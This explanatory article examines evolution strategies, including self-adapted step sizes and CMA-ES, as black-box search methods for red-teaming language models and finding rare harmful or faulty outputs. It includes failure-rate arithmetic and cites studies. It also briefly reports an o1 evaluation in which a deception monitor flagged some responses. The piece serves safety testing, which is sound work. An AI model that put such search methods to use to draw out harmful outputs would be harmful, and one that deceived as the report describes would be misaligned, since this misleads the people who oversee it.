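# Evolution strategies for finding rare failures of language models

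## Rare failures and the ways to look for them

An evolution strategy is a search method that makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps the best and adjusts the size of its changes as it runs. It might help testers search for failures in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Safety training has made harmful and faulty outputs uncommon in these models, and developers want to find the remaining ones before their users do. Whether an evolution strategy can help depends on what makes a failure rare and on how much of the model a tester can see.

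Testers call this work red teaming. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term as structured, often adversarial testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. The simplest form needs a target model (the language model under test), a prompt (the text the tester sends), an output (the text the target model returns) and a judge (a rule, a classifier or another model that scores the output). A failure is an output that the judge scores as unsafe or unwanted.

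Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give a small example with all of these parts. Their target model is Qwen3-8B, an open model that they trained further in secure coding. The prompt asks for one missing expression in a function that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test can leak information about the secret through its running time, so a secure comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens contain. The judge is a parser that flags the plain test.

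Judgements of harmful text are easier to dispute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a trained classifier that gives each output one of five grades between 0 and 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. A lower threshold would have counted more of the same model's outputs as failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. A failure is therefore rare only relative to a particular judge and source of prompts.

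### Rare prompts and rare samples

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A failure may therefore be rare over prompts, because few prompts trigger it, or rare over samples, because a given prompt triggers it in only a few of its outputs.

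Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rarity over prompts alone. Their small models always chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random, so repeating a prompt would have given the same output. They asked how often a randomly generated prompt would make the model output one particular token, and the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Reichherzer and colleagues instead kept one prompt fixed and drew many samples. Angell and colleagues did the same, and report queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

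Outside such experiments the two kinds mix. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the mixture with an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that one output sampled from prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. If a tester sends prompts x₁ to xₙ once each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

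Averaging p(x) over the source of prompts gives the overall failure probability p, the chance that a random prompt, sent once, produces a failure.

Very different models can share the same p. In one, a single prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the others never fail. In another, every prompt fails once in 10,000 samples. A tester who sends random prompts once each will wait equally long, on average, for a failure from either model. Sampling each prompt ten times would take ten times as many samples on the first model and reveal no more failing prompts. On the second, a repeated prompt is as likely to fail as a new one, but searching for better prompts is futile because all prompts are equally likely to fail. Real models seem to lie between the two, somewhat closer to the first. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that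 a small subset of prompt–model pairs accounted for most of the failures it observed, and a search over prompts has to exploit that unevenness.

### What blind sampling costs

The natural yardstick for any search is blind sampling, in which the tester draws prompts independently from a fixed source, sends each one once and learns nothing along the way. One query misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the chance of missing every time has to fall to 5%:

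(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, which gives the handy approximation n ≈ 3/p.

| Failure probability p | Queries for a 50% chance of a hit | Queries for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 |

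Whether these numbers are practical depends on how much compute each query takes. Thirty thousand queries is about three a minute for a week, which is practical when the answers are short and much less so when each query starts a long agent task. At a failure probability of 1 in a million, finishing in a week would require five queries a second.

By the same formula, if n queries produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Reichherzer and colleagues typically saw no failure in 2,000 samples from either the original Qwen3-8B or the version with secure-coding training. Those results put each model's failure rate below about 0.15%, but they don't show whether the training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand samples in total to show that it had made failures rarer.

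Kaur quantifies how much evidence such clean results provide. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) produce no failures. That outcome is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. A benchmark of that size is large enough to be informative for a failure rate of 1 in 100.

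### One failure, many kinds, or a rate

The figures above are for finding one failure, which is enough to prove that the model can produce it and to give developers something to repair. Estimating how often failures occur takes many more queries. With n blind samples, the expected number of failures is np, and the relative error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or a million queries when p is 1 in 10,000. Developers sometimes do measure on a large scale. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's evaluation of its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of the responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, plenty for estimating the rate, but a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would have turned up only about once.

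A search that finds 40 failures in 2,000 queries does not show that the model fails 2% of the time, because the search does not sample prompts at the rates they occur in the original source. Wu and Hilton show how to correct for this by weighting each failure by the ratio of its prompt's probability under the original source to its probability under the search. The correction only works if the search finds failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that estimators of this type often return exactly zero for the rarest events because they never hit a triggering input.

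Another aim is to find many different kinds of failure, so that developers do not repair one and overlook the rest. Blind sampling does this fairly well when the kinds are about equally rare. If there are ten kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, finding one particular kind with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 queries. Finding all ten takes about 53,000, less than twice as many, because the same queries serve for every kind. If some kinds are much rarer than the others, the rarest largely determines how many queries are needed. A search that learns from its results might find those kinds sooner, but it might also use its remaining queries on variations of the first kind it finds. According to *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), most evolutionary searches over prompts pursue a single objective and return one result or a small set.

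### Access to the model and the choice of search

The methods a tester can use depend on the access the developer grants. With black-box access, the tester can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change in input would alter a score). White-box access provides all of these. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe several levels of access in between as grey-box. One of these lets the tester see the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens, which a search could use as a finer score than the text alone.

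Random search uses blind sampling. The tester draws prompts from a list, a template or another language model and keeps those that cause failures. The method needs only black-box access, and all the queries can run at once. The table above gives the expected number of queries. Success depends entirely on the source of the prompts, because the procedure does nothing to improve them.

Gradient-guided search starts from a prompt, uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score most, tests some of them on the model, and repeats. The tests are necessary because the gradient gives only a linear approximation, while text changes in whole tokens. The search needs white-box access to the target model, or an open model to stand in for it.

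Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate prompts. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general loop in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*. The search selects parents by their fitness (the score it tries to raise), mutates and recombines them to produce offspring, chooses the survivors, and repeats. It uses fitness values and no gradients, so black-box access is enough. Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that adapt the size of their mutations during the run.

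Such a search needs only answers from the target model, as a recent experiment shows. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, began each run with 50 prompts. One language model varied and combined them, the target model answered, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored each answer from 0 to 1 for a chosen category of harm, with a 15% deduction for refusals. Each run ended after 2,000 evaluations. With the same number of samples, blind sampling has a 95% chance of catching a failure that has a probability of 0.15%, but only an 18% chance if the probability is 0.01%. The method is an evolutionary search but not an evolution strategy, because it adapts its choice of parents rather than the size of a mutation.

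The score in that experiment is graded, which matters because a judge that returned only pass or fail would leave all candidates tied until one of them failed. Until then, an evolutionary search would be a random search whose candidates stay close to their parents, which may be worse than drawing fresh ones. The advantage over blind sampling has to come from near misses, meaning harmless outputs whose scores indicate that a failure is close.

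Some evidence suggests that failures have a structure that a search can learn. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applied the cross-entropy method, a close relative of evolution strategies, to templates of school mathematics problems. The method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the region where failures have occurred, and it worked because the errors of the three small models tested followed systematic patterns. However, a template with a few variable parts is much simpler to search than free text, and the failures were wrong answers to mathematics problems rather than unsafe outputs.

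A search method that needs only scores suits testers of closed models. Developers of the most capable commercial systems keep the weights private, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside parties often have only a black-box interface, at the developer's discretion. Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues mention that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They also warn that sampling alone cannot cover the space of inputs efficiently, which makes black-box results sensitive to the tester's technique. They add that white-box methods can uncover dangerous behaviour that input-output testing misses. A black-box search can cover the inputs more efficiently than sampling alone, but it still sees only inputs and outputs, so it can miss the same behaviour.

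Access does not settle the choice between evolutionary and random search either, since both need only black-box access to the target model. An evolution strategy is more complicated than random search, so it is worth using only if it improves efficiency or coverage. It is more efficient if it reaches a rare failure with fewer calls to the target model than random search, or than gradient-guided search where that is possible. Coverage is the number of distinct kinds of failure the search finds, out of those that exist or those the tester has listed in advance. Self-adjusting mutations could raise or lower coverage, since large steps carry the search to new kinds of failure and small steps keep it near those it has already found. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a self-adapting strategy with random search on text at equal query budgets, so the choice has to be based on the theory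 of the method and on measurements of its separate parts.

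## The evolution strategy and its self-adapted step sizes

Evolution strategies began in the 1960s as a way of running experiments. As Beyer and Schwefel recount in *Evolution strategies* (2002), students at the Technical University of Berlin gave the method its first decisive test in June 1964, on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. They changed all the settings at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new settings unless they were worse. This worked better than changing one setting at a time or following a discrete version of the gradient.

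The rules don't specify how small a change should be. Two of the students, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, found that the best size depends on how far the search still has to go, so a size that works well at the start works badly later. Evolution strategies therefore adapt the size during the run. Glasmachers, a machine-learning researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, calls this adaptation their decisive distinguishing property in lecture notes.

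### One generation

In the standard form a candidate is a list of n numbers, where n from here on is the number of coordinates rather than the number of queries. A search over prompts also needs an encoding, a rule that turns the numbers into text. Each candidate carries its own step size σ along with its coordinates. In a (μ, λ) strategy, μ parents produce λ offspring, and one generation runs as follows:

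1. Combine the parents. A common choice is to average the coordinates of all μ parents, and their step sizes as well.
2. For each offspring, mutate the step size: σ′ = σ × exp(τ × N(0,1)), where N(0,1) is a random draw from the standard normal distribution.
3. Mutate the coordinates with the new step size, by adding σ′ × N(0,1) to each one, with a fresh draw every time.
4. Score the offspring.
5. Select the μ best offspring as the next parents.

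The second step uses the log-normal rule, which multiplies the step size by a random factor. This keeps σ positive and makes doubling as likely as halving. The constant τ sets how fast the step size can change. Beyer and Schwefel suggest 1/√n as a first guess and 1/√(2n) for problems with many local optima (points better than everything near them but not the best overall). Omeradzic and Beyer (2024), in *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes*, treat 1/√(2n) as the default and trace it to Meyer-Nieberg's doctoral thesis, *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* (2007). With 100 coordinates, this default gives τ = 0.07, so a typical mutation changes the step size by about 7%.

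A (2, 6) strategy in two dimensions is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the best point is (0, 0) and fitness falls with the squared distance from it. One parent is at (4, 2) with a step size of 0.5, and the other is at (2, 2) with a step size of 1.5. Their squared distances are 20 and 8. Averaging the parents gives a starting point of (3, 2), at a squared distance of 13, and a step size of 1.0. With n = 2, τ is 1/√4 = 0.5. The random draws in the table are invented, and the other values are calculated from the rules.

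| Offspring | Draw for the step size | New step size | Draws for the coordinates | New point | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.49 | −1.0, −0.5 | (1.51, 1.25) | 3.8 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.55 | −0.9, −0.8 | (2.51, 1.56) | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.6, −1.1 | (3.66, 0.78) | 14.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.82 | 0.3, 1.2 | (3.25, 2.98) | 19.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.7, 0.9 | (4.56, 4.00) | 36.8 |
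| 6 | −0.6 | 0.74 | −1.2, 0.4 | (2.11, 2.30) | 9.7 |

Offspring 1 and 2 become the parents. Their average is (2.01, 1.41), at a squared distance of 6.0, and their average step size is 1.02. After six evaluations, the squared distance of the search's starting point has fallen from 13 to 6, and the step size has hardly changed.

Each selected mutation has a useful part, which points towards the optimum, and a sideways part, which is close to random. Averaging the mutations preserves the useful parts, which point in similar directions, and largely cancels the sideways parts. Beyer and Schwefel call this genetic repair. It can shrink the sideways part by a factor of up to √μ, which lets the strategy take larger steps than a single candidate could.

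The order of the two mutations matters because selection acts on a step size only through the score of the point it helped to produce. Offspring 5 drew a large step size and landed far out, so selection discarded it along with its step size. If the strategy had moved the coordinates first with the old step size and mutated the step size afterwards, the new step size would have had no effect on the offspring's score, and selection would have kept or discarded step sizes at random.

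A variant gives every coordinate a step size of its own:

σᵢ′ = σᵢ × exp(τ₀ × N₀(0,1) + τ₁ × Nᵢ(0,1)).

All the coordinates share the first draw, which scales the whole mutation up or down, and each coordinate gets its own second draw. Beyer and Schwefel recommend τ₀ = 1/√(2n) and τ₁ = 1/√(2√n), which for 100 coordinates are 0.07 and 0.22. The variant helps when some coordinates need much finer changes than others, but the strategy then has to learn n step sizes from the same scores. Hansen (2006), in *An Analysis of Mutative σ-Self-Adaptation on Linear Fitness Functions*, explains that one of the step sizes can drift so low that changes in its coordinate no longer affect which offspring are selected, so selection cannot correct it. This happens roughly when there are more step sizes to adapt than parents. Separate step sizes also cannot represent a direction that runs diagonally across the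 coordinates, but CMA-ES can.

### Forgetting the parents or keeping them

In the example, the strategy dropped the old parent at (2, 2), even though its squared distance of 8 was better than the 8.7 of offspring 2. A (μ + λ) strategy lets parents compete with their offspring, so the next parents would have been offspring 1 and the old parent, and their average would have had a squared distance of 5.7 instead of 6.0. When Schwefel introduced comma selection in the 1970s, many people thought it absurd to throw away good solutions, and Beyer and Schwefel recall the ridicule.

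Comma selection is used because it helps correct step sizes that are too large. Suppose a parent got its high score from one lucky jump, made with a step size that is far too large. Its offspring inherit roughly the same step size, and nearly all of them score worse. Under plus selection, the parent and its step size survive until an offspring happens to beat it. Comma selection discards the parent after one generation and keeps the best of the offspring, even if they score worse than the parent. These tend to be the ones that moved least, so the step size comes down.

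This works only if there are enough offspring to choose from. Small steps succeed more often than large ones, so weak selection favours them even when larger steps would make faster progress. Beyer and Schwefel advise at least 1/P offspring per parent, where P is the share of mutations that succeed at the best step size. On simple functions P is about one fifth, which means a minimum of about five offspring per parent, but the (2, 6) strategy above has only three.

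Noisy scores strengthen the case for comma selection. A target model that samples its outputs may answer a prompt harmfully once and then harmlessly nine times. If the harmful answer comes first, plus selection keeps the prompt because of one lucky score unless the search samples it again. Comma selection discards the prompt, but the tester can log every failure as it appears, so the search loses only a place to continue from.

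Because plus selection never loses the best candidate, it provably reaches the global optimum eventually, given unlimited time and mutations that can reach every point. A comma strategy can move away from the optimum indefinitely if its steps are too large. Beyer and Schwefel report that plus selection always makes faster progress than comma selection on simple smooth functions when both use the same fixed step size.

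They also recommend plus selection for finite, discrete search spaces. Their example is a travelling-salesman problem with 2,228 cities, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through all of them. A (5, 12) strategy improved briefly and then stalled far from the best tour, while a (5 + 12) strategy kept improving. Prompts are also discrete, so this advice conflicts with the argument from self-adaptation, and the results on the tour problem and on smooth functions don't show which matters more for text. According to Glasmachers, plus selection is the traditional choice, but comma selection is now more widespread.

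### The evolution window

The standard test function shows how much the step size matters. On the sphere function, fitness depends only on the distance R from the best point, and the search tries to minimise x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ². A mutation with step size σ changes the squared distance from R² to about

R² − 2Rσz + nσ²,

where z is the part of the random draw that points towards the optimum. The middle term is the gain. The last term is the price of moving sideways, and it grows with n because almost all of the available directions are sideways.

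The mutation is an improvement if z is larger than nσ/2R. The chance of success therefore depends on the step size relative to the remaining distance, σ* = nσ/R. For large n, it is the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds σ*/2. The simplest strategy, (1 + 1), has one parent and one offspring and keeps the better of the two. Its expected progress per evaluation is R/n times the average of σ*z − σ*²/2, counting failures as zero. The table shows the results and the number of evaluations the strategy needs to halve its distance when n = 100 and σ* stays constant.

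| Relative step size σ* | Chance that a mutation succeeds | Expected progress (in units of R/n) | Evaluations to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.037 | 1,850 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.143 | 480 |
| 1.2 | 27% | 0.202 | 340 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.088 | 790 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 30,000 |

Tiny steps succeed nearly half the time but achieve little, and large steps, which would achieve a lot, almost never succeed. Progress stays above half its maximum only while σ* is between about 0.3 and 2.8, a range that Rechenberg named the evolution window. Steps that are too large slow the search much more than steps that are too small. A step size five times too large needs about ninety times as many evaluations as the best one, while one twelve times too small needs between five and six times as many.

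The window also moves during the search, because σ* contains R and the right step size therefore halves each time the remaining distance halves. Beyer and Schwefel ran a (1 + 1) strategy in ten dimensions with a fixed step size of 1, starting about 32 units from the optimum. At that distance σ* is 0.3, at the lower edge of the window. It passes through its best value at about 8 units from the optimum and reaches 10 at one unit. The run improved for a while and then nearly stopped improving. A comma strategy with a fixed step size does not keep its best position, and it hovers at some distance from the optimum.

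### How well selection tunes the step size

Self-adaptation has to find this window using only the ranking of the offspring. Hansen tested whether it can on a linear function. Any smooth function is approximately linear over very small steps, so a sound method should respond by enlarging them. The (1, 2) strategy failed to do so. When both offspring improved on the parent, selection favoured the larger step size, and when both were worse, it favoured the smaller one. These cases are equally likely on a linear function, so their effects cancelled and the logarithm of the step size followed a random walk.

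The method works with more offspring. Hansen proved that, on a slope, the expected logarithm of the step size grows when fewer than half of the offspring become parents and shrinks when more than half do. This result applies to strategies that average the parents' coordinates and have no built-in bias on the step size. Most practical settings, including the (2, 6) strategy above, select fewer than half of the offspring.

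However, taking the ordinary average of step sizes biases them upwards. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 1.5 is 1.0, but the geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving alike, is 0.87. On a flat function, where the scores carry no information, ordinary averaging makes the step size grow, while in most variants it drifts without direction.

Hansen also warned that self-adapted steps would be far too small in strategies that average many parents, because the best step size grows with μ while selection acts on one offspring at a time. But in Omeradzic and Beyer's experiments on the sphere, the steps were mostly well above the ideal size. Hansen's analysis also allows for this, because the ideal step size falls as the search approaches the optimum, and a strategy that adapts slowly lags behind it.

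### Two other ways to set the step size

The one-fifth rule uses the second column of the table above. A tester cannot measure σ*, since the distance to the optimum is unknown, but can count successes. On the sphere, progress is fastest when 27% of mutations succeed. Rechenberg also studied a very different function, a straight corridor with walls, and found an optimal success rate of 18.4%. He settled on 20% as a compromise. Under the rule, a (1 + 1) strategy keeps σ constant for a number of generations, usually n, and counts the improvements. If more than a fifth of the mutations improved on the parent, it divides σ by a constant between 0.85 and 1, which enlarges σ. If fewer did, it multiplies σ by that constant.

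Others arrived at the same kind of method independently. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) credits Devroye, and Schumer and Steiglitz, alongside Rechenberg. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) describes a version for populations that evaluates the midpoint of the previous population and counts how many current candidates beat it. The step size grows if more than 20% do and shrinks otherwise. This requires one extra evaluation per generation.

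Cumulative step-size adaptation looks at the route the search has taken instead of its success rate. If successive steps keep pointing the same way, the strategy could have covered the ground in fewer, larger steps. If they keep cancelling each other, it is probably jumping back and forth across the optimum. The method keeps a fading sum s of recent steps, called the evolution path, and updates it in each generation:

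s ← (1 − c) × s + √(μ × c × (2 − c)) × z̄,

σ ← σ × exp((‖s‖/E − 1)/D).

Here z̄ is the average of the random draws that produced the μ selected offspring, ‖s‖ is the length of the path, and E is its average length if selection were random, which is close to √n. A path longer than E raises σ, and a shorter one lowers it. With n = 100 coordinates and the common settings c = 1/√n and D = √n, the path covers roughly the last ten generations, and a path 20% longer than expected raises the step size by 2%. All offspring share one step size, so the method avoids the noise of testing a different step size on each.

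Which method is faster depends heavily on its settings. Omeradzic and Beyer compared the two population methods on the sphere with 100 coordinates, 100 parents and 200 offspring. Self-adaptation made normalised progress of 3.5 per generation with the default τ and 1.1 with half that value, in the same units as the table above. Cumulative adaptation made 2.3 with one standard setting and 0.7 with another. They add that slow adaptation usually helps on functions with many local optima and a recognisable overall shape, so the fastest setting on the sphere may be a poor choice elsewhere. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), a software framework for building and comparing strategies, uses cumulative adaptation by default and offers eight alternatives, including a success rule and a form of self-adaptation.

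At a progress of 3.5 per generation, the large population needs about 20 generations, or 4,000 evaluations, to halve the distance. The (1 + 1) strategy needs about 340 evaluations at its best step size. Beyer and Schwefel confirm that (1 + 1) is the most efficient strategy per evaluation on the sphere when scores are exact. Large populations are worth using when the tester can run many evaluations at once, or when scores are so noisy that a strategy comparing only two candidates can choose the worse one. Scores are likely to be that noisy when the target model samples its outputs.

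Convergence proofs partly support this. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers, 2018) bounds the expected time for the (1 + 1) strategy with the one-fifth rule to reach a given fitness on the sphere. Each reduction of the error by a constant factor takes a number of evaluations proportional to n. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (2026) extends such results to strategies that average several parents and set the step size by comparing the length of each generation's average step with its expected length under random selection. The guarantee is for convergence to local minima, and in a search for failures the nearest one may be a prompt that produces a slightly worrying answer, with no failure nearby.

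### The assumption that small changes have small effects

All three methods rely on small changes to a candidate producing, on average, small changes in its fitness, a property Rechenberg called strong causality. This is why tiny steps on the sphere succeed almost half the time, and why a low success rate, a path that doubles back or repeated losses by offspring with large step sizes can indicate that the steps are too long. If fitness changes unpredictably, small steps may fail as often as large ones. The one-fifth rule will then keep shrinking the step size without the success rate ever reaching one fifth, and the search can stall well short of an optimum.

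Discrete candidates cause a related difficulty, because a discrete search has a smallest possible move. In a travelling-salesman problem, that move exchanges a few connections between cities, and even this can change the length of the tour considerably. Schwefel met the problem in his 1965 diploma thesis, which tested a (1 + 1) strategy with whole-number steps on a simple two-dimensional ridge. The search sometimes got stuck at points whose nearest neighbours were all worse, and the longer steps that would have freed it were very unlikely. The remedy was to switch to continuous variables and Gaussian mutations, which is possible when an engineer is varying something like the width of a nozzle. Words are not continuous, so a tester who wants Gaussian mutations must apply them to an encoding and hope that nearby points in it produce prompts with similar scores.

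## CMA-ES and the directions that matter

A strategy with one step size scatters its offspring equally in all directions, in a round cloud. This suits the sphere function, but most functions change much faster in some directions than in others. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns the shape of the cloud as well as its size. *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* (Hansen and Ostermeier, 2001) reports extensive tests of the method, and *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives a later form with its default settings.

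A small example shows what the shape is worth. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 + 50 × (x₁ − x₂)²

has its minimum at (0, 0), in a long valley that runs diagonally across the two coordinates. From the minimum, a step across the valley raises f 100 times as much as an equally long step along it. Suppose the search stands on the valley floor, 10 units from the minimum. The table compares a round cloud with a fitted one, which has the same step size along the valley and a tenth of it across.

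| Step size along the valley | Mutations that improve f, round cloud | Mutations that improve f, fitted cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 49% |
| 1 | 14% | 48% |
| 5 | 6% | 40% |

With a round cloud, the one-fifth rule would keep the step size near 0.5, a twentieth of the remaining distance, because longer steps usually hit the valley walls. Steps drawn from the fitted cloud can be ten times as long and still succeed twice as often.

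A covariance matrix C describes the shape of the cloud. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the mutation in each coordinate, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how strongly two coordinates move together. For the fitted cloud, both variances are 0.505 and the covariance is 0.495, before scaling by the step size. Using a separate step size for each coordinate would leave the covariance at zero. Because this valley is symmetric in the two coordinates, the best step sizes would be equal, which gives the round cloud again.

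Hansen and Ostermeier usually found CMA-ES to be several orders of magnitude faster than a strategy with a single step size on badly scaled functions whose coordinates interact. They expect it to be three to ten times faster on moderately distorted functions, and the two strategies performed almost identically on the sphere function.

### The algorithm in full

The search keeps a mean m (the centre of the cloud), a step size σ, the matrix C and two evolution paths, p_σ and p_c. The tester chooses the first m and σ so that the optimum probably lies within three step sizes of m in each coordinate. C starts as the identity matrix, which gives a round cloud, and both paths start at zero. One generation then runs as follows:

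1. Sample λ candidates: xₖ = m + σyₖ, where each yₖ is a fresh draw from N(0, C), the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The candidates therefore follow N(m, σ²C).
2. Score the candidates and sort them, so that y₁ is the step that led to the best candidate, y₂ to the second best, and so on.
3. Average the best μ steps and move the mean: ȳ = w₁y₁ + … + w_μ y_μ, and m ← m + σȳ.
4. Update the step-size path: p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) × p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) × C^(−1/2) ȳ.
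5. Update the step size: σ ← σ × exp((c_σ/d_σ) × (‖p_σ‖/E − 1)).
6. Update the covariance path: p_c ← (1 − c_c) × p_c + h × √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) × ȳ.
7. Update the covariance matrix: C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) × C + c₁ × p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ × (w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + w_μ y_μ y_μᵀ).

The weights w₁ to w_μ are positive, decrease with rank and sum to 1. By default, μ is half the population size λ, rounded down, and wᵢ is proportional to ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i. In a population of 12, the six weights are about 0.40, 0.25, 0.17, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02. The effective number of parents is μ_eff = 1/(w₁² + … + w_μ²). Here it is about 3.7 instead of 6 because the best candidates count for more.

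The fourth and fifth steps are the cumulative step-size adaptation used by simpler strategies, with an added multiplication by C^(−1/2). This undoes the stretching of the cloud, so the length of the path can be compared with its expected length E whichever direction the search is moving. The constant c_σ sets how quickly earlier steps lose weight in the path, and d_σ damps the changes in σ.

Updating C could in principle adjust the size of the cloud too, but it would be too slow. Hansen calculates that on the sphere function a competitive strategy has to shrink its steps by a factor of about 1.28 within n evaluations, while learning a full matrix takes on the order of n² evaluations.

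In the seventh step, a product such as yyᵀ is the matrix of all pairwise products of the coordinates of y. Adding it to C stretches the cloud along y and makes similar steps more likely. Hansen illustrates this with a round cloud in two dimensions, a selected step of (−0.59, −2.2) and a learning rate of 0.17. After one update, mutations along that step are typically 31% longer than before, and those at right angles to it are 9% shorter.

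The last term of the formula, the rank-μ update, applies this to all the selected steps of the current generation. The term with p_c, the rank-one update, applies it to the path of the mean over many generations. The path preserves information about the sign of each step, which yyᵀ loses because it is the same for y and −y. With single steps, a search that zigzags across a valley therefore stretches C as much as one that keeps moving in the same direction. In the path, opposite steps cancel and consistent ones add up. With 20 coordinates and the default c_c of 0.17, consistent steps can make the path about three times longer than random steps would, while steps that alternate exactly make it about three times shorter.

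The switch h is normally 1. It drops to 0 when p_σ is very long, which indicates that σ is far too small. Without the switch, C would stretch rapidly along a slope when only a larger step size is needed. When h is 0, a minor correction to the seventh step compensates for the missing term.

Hansen and Ostermeier used only the rank-one update. Hansen, Müller and Koumoutsakos (2003) adapted the method to large populations, for users with many processors, and Hansen credits that paper with the rank-μ update. The evolution path matters most when the population is small. In large populations the current generation's steps matter most, so a tester who can send hundreds of queries at once benefits mainly from the rank-μ update.

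The 2016 version also uses the steps from the worse half of the population, giving them negative weights in the covariance update. This narrows the cloud in directions that led to bad candidates. The sum then runs over all λ steps, and the factor in front of C becomes 1 − c₁ − c_μ × (w₁ + … + w_λ), which equals 1 with the default weights. The algorithm rescales the negative terms so that no variance can fall below zero.

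### Curved valleys and local optima

On a bowl like the one above, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. Hansen cites strong empirical evidence for this but notes that a rigorous proof is missing. With that C, the search behaves as if the bowl were a sphere. In Hansen and Ostermeier's experiments, CMA-ES progressed as fast on stretched bowls as on the sphere once it had learned their shape.

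An older method, proposed by Schwefel in 1981, was designed to learn the same shapes by self-adaptation. Each candidate carried n step sizes and n(n − 1)/2 rotation angles, and mutation and selection acted on all of them. When Hansen and Ostermeier rotated the test functions so their axes no longer lined up with the coordinate axes, this method became roughly ten to forty times slower. CMA-ES performed identically on the original and rotated functions because its formulas don't depend on the choice of axes.

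Adapting to local shape can help a search get past local optima. Hansen and Ostermeier compared CMA-ES with a strategy that has one self-adapted step size, using Rastrigin's function, a bowl covered in regular dents, with 20 coordinates. On the evenly scaled version, both got stuck at similar values. When the function was ten times as stretched along one axis as along another, CMA-ES ended at much better values, because its fitted cloud allowed larger steps, which carry a search over small dents. This helps only if the dents sit on an overall slope, which would be missing if failures were separated by nothing but harmless prompts.

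### Only the ranking counts

The algorithm uses the scores only in the second step, to rank the candidates. Replacing every score s with s³, ln s or any other increasing function of s therefore leaves the search unchanged, given the same random draws. The judge only has to rank worse outputs ahead of better ones, so a score of 0.8 doesn't have to mean that an output is twice as bad as one scored 0.4.

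Ranking the candidates also discards the distances between their scores. If one prompt raises the score from 0.10 to 0.11 and another raises it to 0.70, the search uses only the fact that the second did better. A single absurdly high score also does limited damage, because the best candidate gets the same weight however far its score is above the others.

A pass-or-fail threshold turns different scores into equal ones, so it is not an order-preserving change of this kind. If all 12 candidates tie, the sorting routine still returns them in some order and the algorithm still applies its weights, which makes the selection random. With 20 coordinates and a round cloud, the mean moves about 2.3σ in an arbitrary direction. On average, the mean, the shape and the logarithm of σ stay the same, so the search drifts at random.

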